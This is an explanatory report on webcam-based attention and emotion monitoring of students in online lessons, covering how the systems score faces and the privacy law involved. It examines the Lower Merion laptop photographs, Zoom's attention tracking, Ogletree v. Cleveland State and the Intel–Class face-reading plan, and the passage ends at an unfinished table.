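# Webcam attention monitoring of students in online classes: privacy, consent and the ethical objections

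## What webcam attention monitoring is and how it works

Webcam attention monitoring uses a student's own camera to estimate automatically whether the student is paying attention to an online lesson. Software analyses the image of the student's face and sends a result to the teacher, the organisation that runs the learning platform, or the student. *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (2025), a review of the research, also covers systems that combine the webcam with mouse movements, heart rate or a pressure sensor in the seat. The webcam's advantage is that almost every laptop and phone already has one.

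Demand for webcam attention monitoring comes from the difficulty of seeing students on a video call, where they appear as small pictures in a grid or as black squares with names. Developers have tried to address this in two main ways. Gaze estimation uses the camera image to calculate which point on the screen a person is looking at. Engagement inference uses a student's face, posture or behaviour to label them as, for example, bored, confused or engaged. Intel and the teaching-software company Class set out to do this. Many products then reduce their measurements to a single attention score.

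### From a camera frame to a consequence

*Demo* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype monitoring system from the South Korean university KAIST. When a student joins a live lecture on a laptop, the camera takes 30 pictures a second, each up to 640 by 360 pixels. Every picture shows the student's face and whatever is behind it, which in a bedroom might be an unmade bed or a brother walking past. The laptop compresses each picture and sends it over the internet to a server.

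At that point video of the student has left the room, and whoever runs the server could keep it. Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Privacy*, warn that face data on a central server could also be used to identify students. Lee and colleagues kept the images in the server's memory and never wrote them to disk. But whoever runs the server makes that choice, and a student at home has no way to check it.

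The server next finds the face in each picture and marks points on it called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. From the landmarks it calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the face. Common features describe eye movements, blinks, facial expression and head rotation. The KAIST prototype uses just one, the width of the eye divided by its height, which rises as the lids droop. Bodonhelyi and colleagues point out that glasses can cause problems at this stage because reflections hide the eyes.

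Landmarks and features take up far less space than video, so an operator can easily send them and store them for a long time. Some systems send only this data. In *Engage AI*, a tool for virtual classrooms, the student's browser extracts the shapes of the eyes and lips and sends those to the server without the video. Another kind of tool also calculates where the student is looking on the student's side and sends only the gaze coordinates.

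The KAIST server then calculates the average and spread of the eye measurements over a short period and passes them to a classifier, a program trained on examples to distinguish attentive moments from inattentive ones. The examples came from 15 students who watched online lectures and answered about 1,100 prompts about their attention. Given one attentive and one inattentive moment, the classifier ranked the two correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version that also used gaze, emotion and head movement reached 67%, but it needed calibration for each student and more computation.

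The system sends the prediction to a remote database, and a web page displays it as a live graph. The designers intended lecturers to see a graph of the class and students to see their own. The database can keep a lasting record even if no images are saved. In response to the prediction, a lecturer may slow down, call on the student by name, or make a note for later, while a platform may stop the video.

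A much cruder chain will also produce a score. In a tutorial for software developers, Vonage (2022), a company that sells video-calling tools, shows how to compute one from the angle of the head alone. The program measures how far the face has turned sideways and how far it has tilted up or down. Each angle earns 2 points if it is below 10 degrees, a number falling steadily from 2 towards 1 between 10 and 30 degrees, and nothing from 30 degrees on. The attention score is the product of the two:

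attention = (points for turn) × (points for tilt)

A student who faces the camera directly scores 4 (2 × 2), while one who bends 35 degrees over a notebook to write down what the lecturer has just said scores 0 (2 × 0). Each participant's own computer calculates their score twice a second and broadcasts it to everyone on the call, which in a lesson would include the student's classmates.

### Display, recording, analysis and scoring

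Four things can happen to the student's picture, and people arguing about webcams often don't distinguish between them. Display means other people see the picture live. Recording means somebody keeps it. Analysis means software extracts information from it, whether or not any person looks. Scoring means attaching a judgment to the student or to the class.

Webcam monitoring can involve watching students, recording them, analysing the video and scoring their engagement, and a system may do some of these without the others. The KAIST prototype analyses and scores without recording. With *Engage AI*, a lecturer can get feedback on the engagement of students whose video the lecturer never sees. A school that records lessons only for absent pupils still holds material that somebody could analyse later. Such analysis has become easier with general-purpose models that accept pictures and text together,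 the subject of *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026). A user can ask these models in ordinary words how engaged a student looks, without training them for the task, though how well they judge engagement is a separate question. A school that says it does not record may therefore still watch, analyse or score students' video.

OpenEduCat sells software for running schools. Its user guide, *Track Live Class Attentiveness*, describes tracking that begins automatically when students join a live session with their video on. Each student gets a score from 0 to 100%. The teacher's dashboard shows green above 70%, red below 40% and grey when a camera is off, and the guide advises teachers to ask students marked grey to turn their cameras on. The system also alerts the teacher when attention is low. According to the company, it does not store the video used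 for tracking, recording is a separate option, students must consent, and an opt-out is "available if needed". The guide describes the scores as aggregated and anonymised, yet it also offers a breakdown by student and a report for "individual tracking". A single score for the whole class would fit that description, but a breakdown by student has to identify each student.

MorphCast offers *Emotion AI Video Conference*, a video-call service also available as a Zoom plugin, which gives live readings of attention, engagement and mood. It names teachers among its intended customers. The company says its model runs in the browser, facial data never leaves the device, and users can opt out of emotional data processing at any time. It also says it securely stores the processed information, including attention levels, and that hosts can look up the most engaged attendees afterwards. Both companies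 therefore make their privacy promise about the video but keep the results for later review.

### Covert, passive and openly disclosed monitoring

In this report, monitoring is covert if nobody has told the student about it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, uses the term in *Data protection and monitoring workers* for monitoring designed to keep people unaware. This report also includes features the school forgot to mention, because students are just as unaware of them.

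Passive monitoring runs in the background and requires no action from the student. It can be disclosed, although people sometimes use "passive" as a polite word for "covert". OpenEduCat's tracking is passive, and it is also disclosed if the school follows the guide's advice to explain its purpose to students. A pop-up question every few minutes about whether the student is still following would be disclosed but not passive. A student can be told exactly how a system works and still have no way to refuse it.

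Exam proctoring uses much of the same technology, including face detection and gaze estimation, to check identity and look for cheating during a test that lasts a few hours. Attention monitoring runs during ordinary lessons, perhaps every lesson of a term, and looks for lapses that everyone has. *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for ViBe, an Indian platform with disclosed but compulsory monitoring throughout a course. The need to protect the integrity of exams does not justify monitoring lessons, where there is nothing to cheat on.

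### Looking, attending and learning

A camera can at best observe where a student is looking. Teachers want to know whether the student is paying attention because they care about learning, but looking, paying attention and learning can each occur without the others.

Students who are taking notes can be paying attention without looking at the screen. *I Cannot See Students Focusing on My Presentation; Are They Following Me?* (Das, Chakraborty and Mitra, 2022) describes Stungage, a system designed to account for this. It skips most of the lecture and checks students only when the slides show something to look at, such as an animation or a diagram. When the researchers removed this restriction and tracked students continuously, most of the errors involved students who were taking notes.

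Students who look at the screen without paying attention are harder to detect. A student reading a news article in another browser tab keeps a still face and a steady gaze towards the screen. To detect this, Stungage compares a coarse summary of what is on the student's screen with what is on the lecturer's. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, it scored 0.88 overall but a median of only 0.54 on article reading. A deeper problem is that, for their tests, Das and colleagues counted students as engaged if they had the presentation open and were looking at it. Someone who stares at the right slide while planning dinner would count as engaged, and no test against that standard could reveal the mistake.

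Psychologists use the term mind wandering for when a student's thoughts drift from the lesson to something else, such as dinner plans. It takes up roughly 30% of study time. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* that it has no objective marker in behaviour or in the brain, so researchers still have to ask people. They also tested detection methods on 14 datasets, including webcam recordings of students in Korea watching lectures at home. The best method on those recordings caught 53.5% of the wandering moments, and 35.4% of its alerts were correct. The rest flagged attentive students. Random alerts would have been correct about 25% of the time, so the method did better than chance, but a teacher who acted on an alert would usually be wrong. The recordings cover only ten students, so the exact percentages deserve little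 weight.

Attention is also an imperfect guide to learning. A student may follow every word of an explanation and learn little, because she already knew the material or because it is far beyond her. Another may drift off for five minutes, notice, and go back over the passage until it makes sense. Bodonhelyi and colleagues estimate that mind wandering accounts for about 7% of the variation in learning outcomes. That is enough to matter to a teacher, but it means even a perfect detector of mind wandering would reveal rather little about who had learned the material.

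A study with a commercial product shows how an attention score could mislead. In *Analysis of the Emotional State of Students Based on Cognitive Technologies*, Hlazunova, Kravchenko and colleagues (2026) used MorphCast in online lectures with 41 Ukrainian undergraduates, who had given written consent. The average attention score was 87.5 during a presentation, 83.3 during discussion and 80.2 during practical work. A teacher who relied on the score alone would have cut the practical work first, but the researchers singled it out for its motivational value because the students' expressions were positive. The students may have been tired by then, since every group had the three parts in the same order, or they may have been looking down at their work.

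### Consent, data minimisation and proportionality

Valid consent is the first of three legal ideas that recur in disputes over these systems. It means agreement that is informed, specific, freely given and open to withdrawal without penalty. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a plain-language summary from the European Data Protection Board, explains what EU law requires. The person must know beforehand who is collecting what and why, must be able to agree to one purpose and refuse another, and must signal agreement by a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box is not enough. The person must also have a real choice, which an imbalance of power can take away. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For online services offered directly to children under 16, a parent must give or authorise the consent, though countries may lower that age to 13.

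Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than the purpose needs. If the purpose is to tell a lecturer that the class has stopped following, a class-level score is enough, and keeping each student's scores for a term is more than the purpose needs. The ICO warns of "function creep", in which an organisation gradually uses data more widely than it first intended.

Proportionality asks whether a measure is worth its intrusion. The EDPS (2020), the supervisor that oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats every use of personal data as a limit on a fundamental right, which must therefore be both necessary and proportional. British courts divide the test into four questions. Lord Reed set them out in a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Bank Mellat*, and UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces them back to a Canadian judgment of 1986.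 Put plainly, and applied to a lesson, they are:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Helping students to learn may well be.
2. Does the measure actually serve the aim? A score unrelated to attention would fail here.
3. Would something less intrusive do the job? A teacher could ask a question or set a short quiz.
4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected?

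In a workplace example from the ICO, an employer finds that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded, and responds by giving managers automatic webcam images of staff. The regulator considers this likely to be unlawful because login times would have shown the same thing. It adds that people expect considerably more privacy at home than at work.

Critics of attention monitoring in online lessons raise five main objections:

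- The camera brings the school's observation into a bedroom or a family kitchen.
- The software mistakes ordinary behaviour, such as writing or thinking, for inattention.
- A student who has to attend the lesson has no real choice about the monitoring that comes with it.
- Students should be free to manage their own attention, and constant checking takes that away.
- The penalty for a flag can be far heavier than a moment's glance away from the screen deserves.

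## Three disputes over watching students at home: Lower Merion, Zoom and Cleveland State

People may object to a webcam attention system in a student's bedroom because nobody told the student, because it uses a camera, or because the camera is in a home, and it is hard to tell which objection matters most. Three American disputes help to separate them. The Lower Merion school district in Pennsylvania secretly photographed pupils at home but never tried to measure their attention. Zoom measured attention without using the camera. Cleveland State University in Ohio openly asked a student to show a bedroom to the camera before a test.

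### Lower Merion: photographs that families did not know about

In September 2008 the Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, began giving every pupil at one of its two high schools an Apple laptop to use at school and at home. The other high school followed a year later, bringing the total to about 2,300 laptops. They ran LANrev, a program that let technicians maintain thousands of computers from one place and included TheftTrack, a feature for finding stolen machines. The fullest account of what happened next is the *Report of Independent Investigation* (2010), which the district commissioned from the law firm Ballard Spahr after a pupil sued.

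Two staff members could start TheftTrack by picking a laptop from a list and choosing whether to collect its internet address, a screenshot, a webcam photograph, or all three. The laptop then sent the chosen items to the district's server every 15 minutes while it was awake and online, until someone turned the tracking off. TheftTrack could not record sound or video, and staff could not choose the exact moment a photograph was taken.

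The district had a legitimate aim, and the feature sometimes worked. It helped police recover six laptops stolen from a school locker room, and a teacher's laptop that travelled to Pakistan and back. But there were less invasive ways to look for a computer. Education Week (2010) reported that technology experts considered GPS devices far less intrusive. TheftTrack itself could collect only a laptop's internet address, and the district often used it that way.

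Families knew none of this. The district made them sign rules for using its computer network, but those rules dated from at least two years before the laptop scheme and did not cover TheftTrack. Its letters about laptop insurance did not mention TheftTrack either. The principal of Harriton High School told the investigators that he had asked the director of technology whether to inform pupils and parents, and that she had said no because telling them would make the feature less effective. Five of the nine members of the school board had children with the laptops, and Ballard Spahr found no evidence that any member understood how much TheftTrack could collect.

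In August 2008, shortly before the first laptops went out, a pupil who had interned in the technology department warned its director by email that families ought to know what the software could do, and that keeping quiet could cause "a huge uproar". The director replied seven minutes later that there was no plan to monitor students at home and, she believed, no technical way to do it. "I suggest you take a breath and relax," she added. With her approval, a technician then told the former intern that the software did take occasional camera shots, but only when somebody had reported a laptop stolen or missing, and the former intern accepted this explanation.

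The only sign a pupil might have noticed was a small green light beside the webcam. In answer to a question about disabling a laptop's camera, the same technician said that the camera could not work without the light, "so if it is on, they will know it". Some pupils and teachers saw the light flicker, and some teachers covered their cameras. But the light comes on for any program that uses the camera, including an ordinary video chat, so people could not tell from it who was using the camera or why. The investigators thought TheftTrack was very unlikely to have caused a flicker on a laptop outside the tracked group.

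### How the Robbins family found out

On 20 October 2009 Blake Robbins, a 15-year-old at Harriton, handed in a laptop with a broken screen and was lent another. Staff then realised that his family owed insurance fees, so he should not have had a laptop to take home. At 1.10 that afternoon a staff member asked for the laptop to be tracked. By 3.55 a technician had reported that it was online at Robbins's home.

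That established where the laptop was, though the internet address alone would have been enough. The tracking still ran until 4 November and produced 210 webcam photographs and 218 screenshots. Some showed Robbins asleep in bed, according to the family's lawyer, quoted in eSchool News' *Pa. school district settles webcam spy lawsuits for $610K* (2010). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010) reported that one showed Robbins's father inside the house.

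An online chat in one of the screenshots worried a technician, who put the images in folders for the principal and an assistant principal. The principal advised against raising them without further evidence, because they concerned life outside school, but the assistant principal later decided to raise them anyway. According to the family's account, quoted by Courthouse News, she told Robbins that the school believed he had "engaged in improper behavior in his home" and cited a webcam photograph as evidence. The two sides disagree about what she said, and the school did not discipline Robbins. But a feature meant for catching thieves had led to a conversation about a pupil's private conduct, which is the "function creep" that the ICO warns of.

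The family sued in February 2010 on behalf of all pupils with the laptops and their families. In *Robbins v. Lower Merion School District*, they claimed that the district had broken federal laws against intercepting communications and against accessing computers and stored messages without permission. They also sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law and its common law of privacy, and under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by government bodies, including public school districts.

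Staff had started TheftTrack 177 times on pupils' laptops over two school years. In 101 of those cases it collected only internet addresses. In the other 76 it could collect images, and the investigators found 30,564 webcam photographs and 27,428 screenshots on the district's systems. These are minimum figures, because staff had periodically deleted images and the investigators could not recover all of them.

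Most of the images had nothing to do with finding a laptop. Ballard Spahr traced 87% of them to 12 laptops that staff had forgotten to stop tracking after the laptops were found. The worst case involved the six laptops from the locker room, which the police recovered within a week. The district gave them back to pupils but left the tracking on for months. Those six account for nearly 35,000 images, about 60% of the total, taken while pupils whom nobody suspected of anything had the laptops. The tracking of most of them stopped only when a technician cleared the database because it was running slowly.

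The law firm found no evidence that staff had used TheftTrack to "spy" on pupils, and blamed missing policies and overzealous technicians. That conclusion deserves more caution than the numbers. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *PA Webcam Spying Case Resolved* (2011) points out that the firm was the district's own counsel, and the firm acknowledged that it could not establish with certainty how often anyone had looked at the images. The motive may not have mattered much to the pupils, because carelessness had still put photographs taken of them at home on a server that up to 16 members of staff could open.

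After the tracking stopped, investigators had to look through the photographs to describe them. Many showed walls, empty rooms or classrooms, but many others showed students and relatives at home. A second family, the Neills, went to court to stop the images from spreading further. Their draft order, which the ACLU of Pennsylvania (2010) published, would have barred anyone in the case from passing on an image without the written consent of the student whose laptop had taken it.

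The district settled in October 2010 for $610,000. According to WHYY's *$610,000 settlement ends laptop spying case*, $175,000 went into a trust for Robbins, $10,000 to a second student who had sued, and $425,000 to their lawyer. The district also gave up the tracking program. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether taking the photographs had broken the law.

### Zoom: a judgment of attention without a camera

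Zoom's attendee attention tracking was a much smaller intrusion. According to *Attendee Attention Tracking on Zoom* (2020), a Western University of Health Sciences help page for staff and students, the software checked whether each participant had Zoom "in focus", meaning open and active, while someone was sharing a screen. If Zoom had been out of focus for more than 30 seconds, a mark appeared beside the participant's name in the host's list. The feature used no audio or video and didn't show the host what the participant was doing instead.

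Zoom's reports on a meeting's participants also included an "attentiveness score", which could be kept after the lesson. It was unclear how Zoom calculated the score. On the company's developer forum, vzhang1 asked in *Question about the removed feature Attendee Attention Tracking* whether it took account of facial expressions. A Zoom employee replied that he did not have the details.

The tracking was off unless a host turned it on, according to the technology site How-To Geek. Zoom described it in its public documentation, so students who looked could learn that it existed. But participants could not see whether it was running in their own meeting and got no warning, according to a critical explainer on the site matutorial. A lecturer who turned it on without telling the class was therefore monitoring students covertly.

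In March 2020, as lessons and office work moved onto Zoom, people began to notice its attention tracking. HuffPost warned employees and students to "beware". A false claim spread that hosts could see which programs everyone on a call was running. Tsai (2020), in *Zoom Attention Tracking and Facebook*, reproduced it next to an accurate description by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Some critics also confused separate problems. Input called the tool "ripe for exploitation" and cited a complaint by the privacy group EPIC, but then described an unrelated fault that allowed access to users' webcams without their knowledge. Zoom was partly responsible for the confusion because participants had no way to check what the host could see.

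The most telling criticism concerned accuracy. Consumer Reports noted that the alert went off when someone clicked away to follow a document related to the meeting, according to FenderBender's *Zoom Updates User Privacy and Security* (2020). In a lesson, the alert would flag a student who opened the assigned reading or typed notes in another program, just as it would flag one who was shopping online. It would also miss a student who left Zoom open and looked at a phone.

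Zoom removed the feature on 1 April 2020 and confirmed the next day that the removal was permanent, according to the National University of Singapore's *Can I track my attendee's attention?*. Its notice to customers, reproduced by the University of Hong Kong (2020), cited "our commitment to the security and privacy of our customers". The notice doesn't establish which criticism persuaded the company. Bernoff's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan takes a step in the right direction* lists other complaints Zoom faced, including that it sent data to Facebook and made inaccurate claims about its encryption, and dropping a minor feature was an easy concession. Still, Zoom presented the removal as a privacy measure, even though the feature had never used the webcam to watch anyone.

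There is a reasonable case that the feature did not breach privacy. It showed one small fact about each person, and only while someone was presenting. matutorial compared it to the read receipts in messaging apps, which show that someone has opened a message. A teacher in a classroom can see who has a magazine open, and that is not usually considered a breach of privacy.

Zoom's mark told the host that a student had gone elsewhere on their own computer, which at home is often also where the student writes to friends or looks up a medical symptom. The host couldn't see what the student was doing but could ask about it. The mark also identified the student by name to someone who might be grading them. Users of messaging apps are at least told about read receipts, and several apps let them turn the receipts off. Students on Zoom got no notice of the mark and couldn't turn it off. Privacy includes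 some control over what other people can find out and conclude about a person, and students can lose that control even when no one is watching them through a camera.

Zoom's feature never captured or sent video, and it did well on data minimisation because it showed only a mark beside a name. The objections to secrecy and wrong judgments still applied, and they would also apply to a tool that sends gaze coordinates instead of video. This counts against the idea that an attention monitor is acceptable as long as it avoids video.

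### Ogletree v. Cleveland State: twenty seconds in a bedroom

The third dispute concerned an examination, but it is the only one of the three in which a court gave a reasoned decision about a camera in a student's home. The facts come from the amended opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022).

Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State, a public university, in the spring of 2021, when the pandemic had moved most classes online. According to the complaint, Ogletree couldn't take tests on campus because of health problems. In January Ogletree objected to a line in the syllabus that let staff ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it three days later. On 17 February, about two hours before a test, the university's testing service emailed Ogletree that a proctor would check the student's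 surroundings after all. Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around the work area and that there was no time to put them away.

When the test began, the proctor asked for a scan of the room and Ogletree complied. The scan took less than a minute, perhaps only ten seconds. The proctor saw no tax documents, but other students taking the test could see such scans, and an outside company kept the recording.

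Judge J. Philip Calabrese first had to decide whether the room scan was a "search". Under the Fourth Amendment, a search takes place when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that the person holds and that society accepts as reasonable. The university argued that room scans were routine and that nobody else had complained. The judge answered that students could still reasonably expect privacy even if the practice was common and most of them went along with it. Cameras are common, but the public still cannot use them to look into a bedroom without the owner's consent.

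The university also argued that Ogletree had been free to refuse, citing *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search. The recipient could refuse the visit but would then lose the benefit. Judge Calabrese saw two main differences. College attendance is not a benefit to which all citizens are entitled, and Cleveland State's rule varied by proctor and professor, with "uncertain consequences" for anyone who refused. The proctor testified that if a student refused, she would have let them take the test and then told the professor, but a student could only guess what the professor would do. Attention monitoring can create the same uncertainty if a school lets students opt out without saying how teachers will treat those who do.

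Having found a search, the judge asked whether it was reasonable, and weighed four things:

- **The privacy interest.** The home has the strongest protection in American law, and Ogletree was an adult who had chosen to enrol.
- **The intrusion.** The scan was brief, and Ogletree could choose where to point the camera. Against that stood the short notice, the inconsistent rules, the lack of other options during the pandemic, and the fact that classmates could watch.
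- **The university's purpose.** Both sides agreed that preventing cheating was legitimate.
- **Whether the scan worked.** The university offered little evidence that it did. A student could still keep notes in another room, and staff who used scans only now and then could hardly show that they were essential.

Only the university's purpose weighed in its favour, and Ogletree won. The legal test resembles the proportionality test British courts use, except that the Fourth Amendment does not require the least intrusive method. The judge still considered alternatives, including a final paper instead of an exam, and software that blocks other programs during an exam.

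The first ruling came in August 2022. Ogletree's lawyer thought it was the first of its kind in the country, according to the ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment*. In December the judge added a permanent injunction that bars Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room unless it offers a reasonable alternative or gets Ogletree's express consent. He refused to extend it to other students, since nobody else had objected and some circumstances were particular to Ogletree. The university told the court it had changed its policy, but the judge declined to assess the change without evidence.

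Both sides appealed. PacerMonitor (2022), a service that tracks court dockets, lists the appeal as closed on 4 December 2023 but gives no outcome. Even when fully in force, a district court's decision does not bind other courts, so its reasoning matters more than its result.

### Privacy in the home, and the people who share it

All three disputes involved homes, and in two of them a camera showed the inside of one. One objection is that a bedroom may show a student's religion, medicines or lack of money, which a teacher would not learn from seeing the same student at a desk in school. Another is that a camera can also record people who never joined the class or, like Robbins's father, never borrowed a laptop. The Robbins lawsuit included pupils' families among those the district had allegedly wronged.

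Ogletree's case shows how hard it can be to keep other people out of view. Ogletree lived with a mother and two siblings, who were all home during the test. The university required students to take tests alone and without interruption, and the bedroom was the only suitable place. A student in a crowded home may have to choose between showing the camera their family in a shared room and showing it their bedroom, their most private space.

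Emami-Naeini, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Towards Remote Communications During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 220 adults in May 2020, about half of whom were attending learning sessions online. In response to open questions that did not mention privacy, participants raised concerns about privacy from both the other people in the meeting and the people at home. When socialising online, they worried mainly about their households, but for work and study they valued both kinds of privacy. Many also felt that they had no say over whether their webcam was on, which bears on whether students can freely consent. The questions did not cover attention software, and the participants were mostly young adults on a paid survey site, so the survey is better evidence of what people worry about than of how many do.

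The usual answer is that students can sit against a blank wall or blur the background, which helps and may be enough for an ordinary video call. But not every student has a blank wall available, and blurring doesn't hide a sister who leans in to ask a question. Blurring also hides the room only from classmates if the analysis software receives the original picture, which it may, depending on the stage at which the picture is blurred.

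Scoring attention adds a problem that ordinary video calls don't have, because the household can affect the score. If that sister makes the student turn by more than 30 degrees, the formula in Vonage's tutorial gives a score of zero. Students with a quiet room of their own would tend to score higher than students without one, even if both were listening equally well.

### From a short scan to a whole lesson

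Some of the reasoning in *Ogletree* applies more strongly to a camera that runs throughout a lesson. A 50-minute lesson lasts 150 times as long as a 20-second scan, and a course has many lessons. Ogletree had two hours' warning and could aim the camera, but no student can keep a household out of the picture for a whole term. The KAIST prototype also takes 30 pictures a second, so it would exceed Lower Merion's total number of webcam photographs in about 17 minutes. Its designers did not save the pictures, which greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but the camera still captures the inside of the room.

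Schools also have a weaker reason to monitor attention than to scan rooms before exams. Monitoring attention doesn't prevent cheating, so a school would have to show that it helps students learn. Judge Calabrese was not persuaded by a room scan with little evidence to support it, and it isn't clear that the KAIST classifier, which did only somewhat better than guessing, would fare better.

Other parts of the case give much less support to objections to webcam monitoring in lessons. A room scan is meant to inspect the room, whereas a lesson camera points at the student and usually shows only what is behind them. A court might see that as closer to an ordinary video call than to a search. The alternatives Ogletree's side proposed included recording students throughout a test and using AI to detect suspicious movement, which are also forms of monitoring. The judge accepted that other safeguards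 would serve the university's purpose and noted that the university already used some of them. He did not rule on whether those methods were lawful, but his decision was not a general rejection of watching students through a webcam.

The decision may also be least useful to school pupils, who have the least choice. The judge contrasted Ogletree with these pupils, who are minors, must attend by law, and have a weaker privacy interest under earlier Supreme Court cases. Those cases were about matters such as drug testing, and a court might decide differently about a camera in a child's bedroom, but *Ogletree* does not settle that question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains that the decision also depended on Cleveland State being a public institution. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private university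 or a software company acting on its own account. A public university could avoid several of the criticisms by announcing its monitoring before enrolment and applying the same rule to everyone.

Secrecy, the camera and the home are therefore separate problems with separate remedies. A letter to parents would have ended the secrecy at Lower Merion, but the district would still have had a photograph of a man in his own house. Cleveland State's case is close to that situation, since the student knew about the camera and the court still found the intrusion unreasonable. Zoom's case didn't involve a camera. A notice on the screen would have ended the secrecy, but a student who opened the assigned reading would still have had a mark beside their name.

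## Intel and Class: reading boredom and confusion from faces

Hosts using Zoom's attention tracking could see that a student had clicked away, but had to guess why. In 2022, two years after Zoom dropped the feature, Intel and a company whose software runs on top of Zoom planned to automate this guesswork by using the webcam to label students as bored, distracted or confused.

Class Technologies (2022), which most press reports call Classroom Technologies, sells Class, a program that adds registers, quizzes and other teaching tools to Zoom. On 23 March it announced a partnership with Intel, which had already produced a proof of concept to help teachers see when students were less engaged. The announcement did not mention faces or cameras. Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) revealed those details the next month.

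According to Protocol, the camera would capture images of the student's face, and Intel's software would combine them with information about what the student was working on. A frown during a hard exercise might then count differently from one during an introductory video. The teacher would get the software's estimate of the student's state.

Michael Chasen, the chief executive of Class, did not yet know how the two products would fit together. He expected to try the system with a college that already used Class. His company was not paying Intel for the test.

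### The companies' case

Sinem Aslan, an Intel researcher who helped develop the system, told Protocol that the aim was "one-on-one tutoring at scale". A tutor can go back a step when a pupil looks confused, but a lecturer with 200 students on a call cannot do that for each of them. Aslan also argued that it helps to detect boredom early, because very bored students eventually stop following the material.

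Intel had tried the system in physical classrooms, and some of the teachers found it useful. One reported catching "emotional challenges" among students that would otherwise have been impossible to anticipate. The quotation comes from a document Intel supplied, and it shows that the teacher found the output convincing but doesn't establish that the output was accurate.

Both companies said they did not want to punish anyone. Aslan said Intel did not want a surveillance system, and Chasen said the reading would be one signal among several. He also conceded that the technology was not fully mature and that nobody yet knew whether its results were related to students' performance. Intel defended its research in an email to Gizmodo, saying it worked with students, teachers and parents and followed strict privacy policies. But Gizmodo's *Emotion-Tracking Software Could Ding Your Kid for Looking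 Bored in Math* reports that Intel did not explain how it would protect students' privacy with this system or whether faces can reveal engagement.

### The critics' case

Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Protocol that students' faces reveal little even in person, especially when they don't understand something. That could be an argument for giving teachers some help. Dancey asks students to write down the "muddiest point" of a lecture, then goes through the answers with the class. She learns what confused them as well as that they were confused, without using a camera. To show that face analysis was proportionate, a school would have to explain why this wasn't enough.

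Intel's system also needed cameras to stay on. Dancey's programme had made them optional, partly because students could take part by microphone or chat. She added that some students worried about others seeing how they lived. Video also drains batteries and uses a lot of data, which costs money for a student who connects through a phone. A school that relied on face analysis would have to require cameras or accept having no readings for some students.

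Even a correct reading of a student's face can mislead a teacher. Todd Richmond of the Pardee RAND Graduate School said that a student with personal problems might need to be distracted for a while. Biometric Update's *Affective computing draws Intel's attention, prompts debate* adds that a reaction at home may have nothing to do with the lesson. Intel's contextual information would cover the exercise on the screen but not an argument in the next room, so a teacher might explain the exercise again to a student who was reacting to the argument.

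Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, asked whether students could contest a wrong result. She also pointed out that teachers and administrators could use the readings to penalise students whatever Intel intended, and Gizmodo gave a poor participation mark as an example. Dancey feared that universities would hold low readings against lecturers up for promotion. These were predictions about a system no college had yet adopted, though false flags did later occur in a live course on ViBe.

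### What became of the partnership

In a further statement to Protocol four days after its report, Intel said it had "no near-term plans to productize the technology" and would continue the research with Class. In his post *Class is partnering with Intel to improve virtual learning*, Chasen had promised more news soon. But when Class released an engagement score, it measured participation instead of reading students' faces.

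By 2025 Class was selling Learner Engagement Scoring, which updates every 30 seconds during a lesson. Class's announcement does not mention Intel or facial expressions. Attendance, word count, screen sharing and stars received count most towards the score. Talk time, raised hands, chat and reactions count for less, and "focus" and video use for less still.

It is unclear whether the criticism ended the face-reading plan. Intel gave no reason in its statement, and the system may not have worked well enough. The European Union has since banned emotion inference in education, with narrow exceptions, so a revival would have a smaller market.

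Counting participation avoids guessing at feelings, but a quiet student who follows everything will score badly. The colours are relative to the class. Green means above the average and amber means at it, so a student can be red even in a lesson where everyone takes part. Because video use counts a little, keeping the camera off may still lower a student's score.

### What the psychologists' labels could establish

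Intel had used laptops with 3D cameras to record students in real classrooms, and trained its models on the recordings. Psychologists watched the recordings and labelled the emotions they saw, and the researchers used a recording only when at least two of three labellers agreed. Nese Alyuz Civitci, a machine-learning researcher at Intel, told Protocol that the differences between emotional states were tiny and she found them really hard to identify.

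Requiring only two of three psychologists to agree on a label is a low bar. If three people chose at random among three equally likely labels, at least two of them would match 78% of the time, because only 6 of the 27 possible combinations are all different. Psychologists do not choose at random, but agreement between two of the three doesn't prove that. The rule also discards the moments on which all three disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge and which software in a live lesson would still have to label.

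Intel's researchers had measured agreement more carefully in an earlier study, *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (Okur, Alyuz and colleagues, 2019). Five American and five Turkish experts watched the same 14 hours of recordings of ten Turkish pupils and labelled the pupils as satisfied, bored or confused. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.585 among the Turkish experts, 0.472 among the Americans and 0.379 among all ten.

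The two groups also used the labels in different proportions, and detectors trained on each group's labels performed differently. What the software classified as boredom therefore depended partly on where the labellers came from. The study was small, but it was Intel's own and supports the critics' point about culture.

It also casts some doubt on the need for a camera. Okur and colleagues trained one detector on video and another on records from the pupils' maths platform, such as time spent, hints used and failed attempts, along with the pupil's gender. They compared the two by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many flags are right with how many real cases the detector finds:

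| What pupils were doing | Whose labels | Video | Platform records |
|---|---|---|---|
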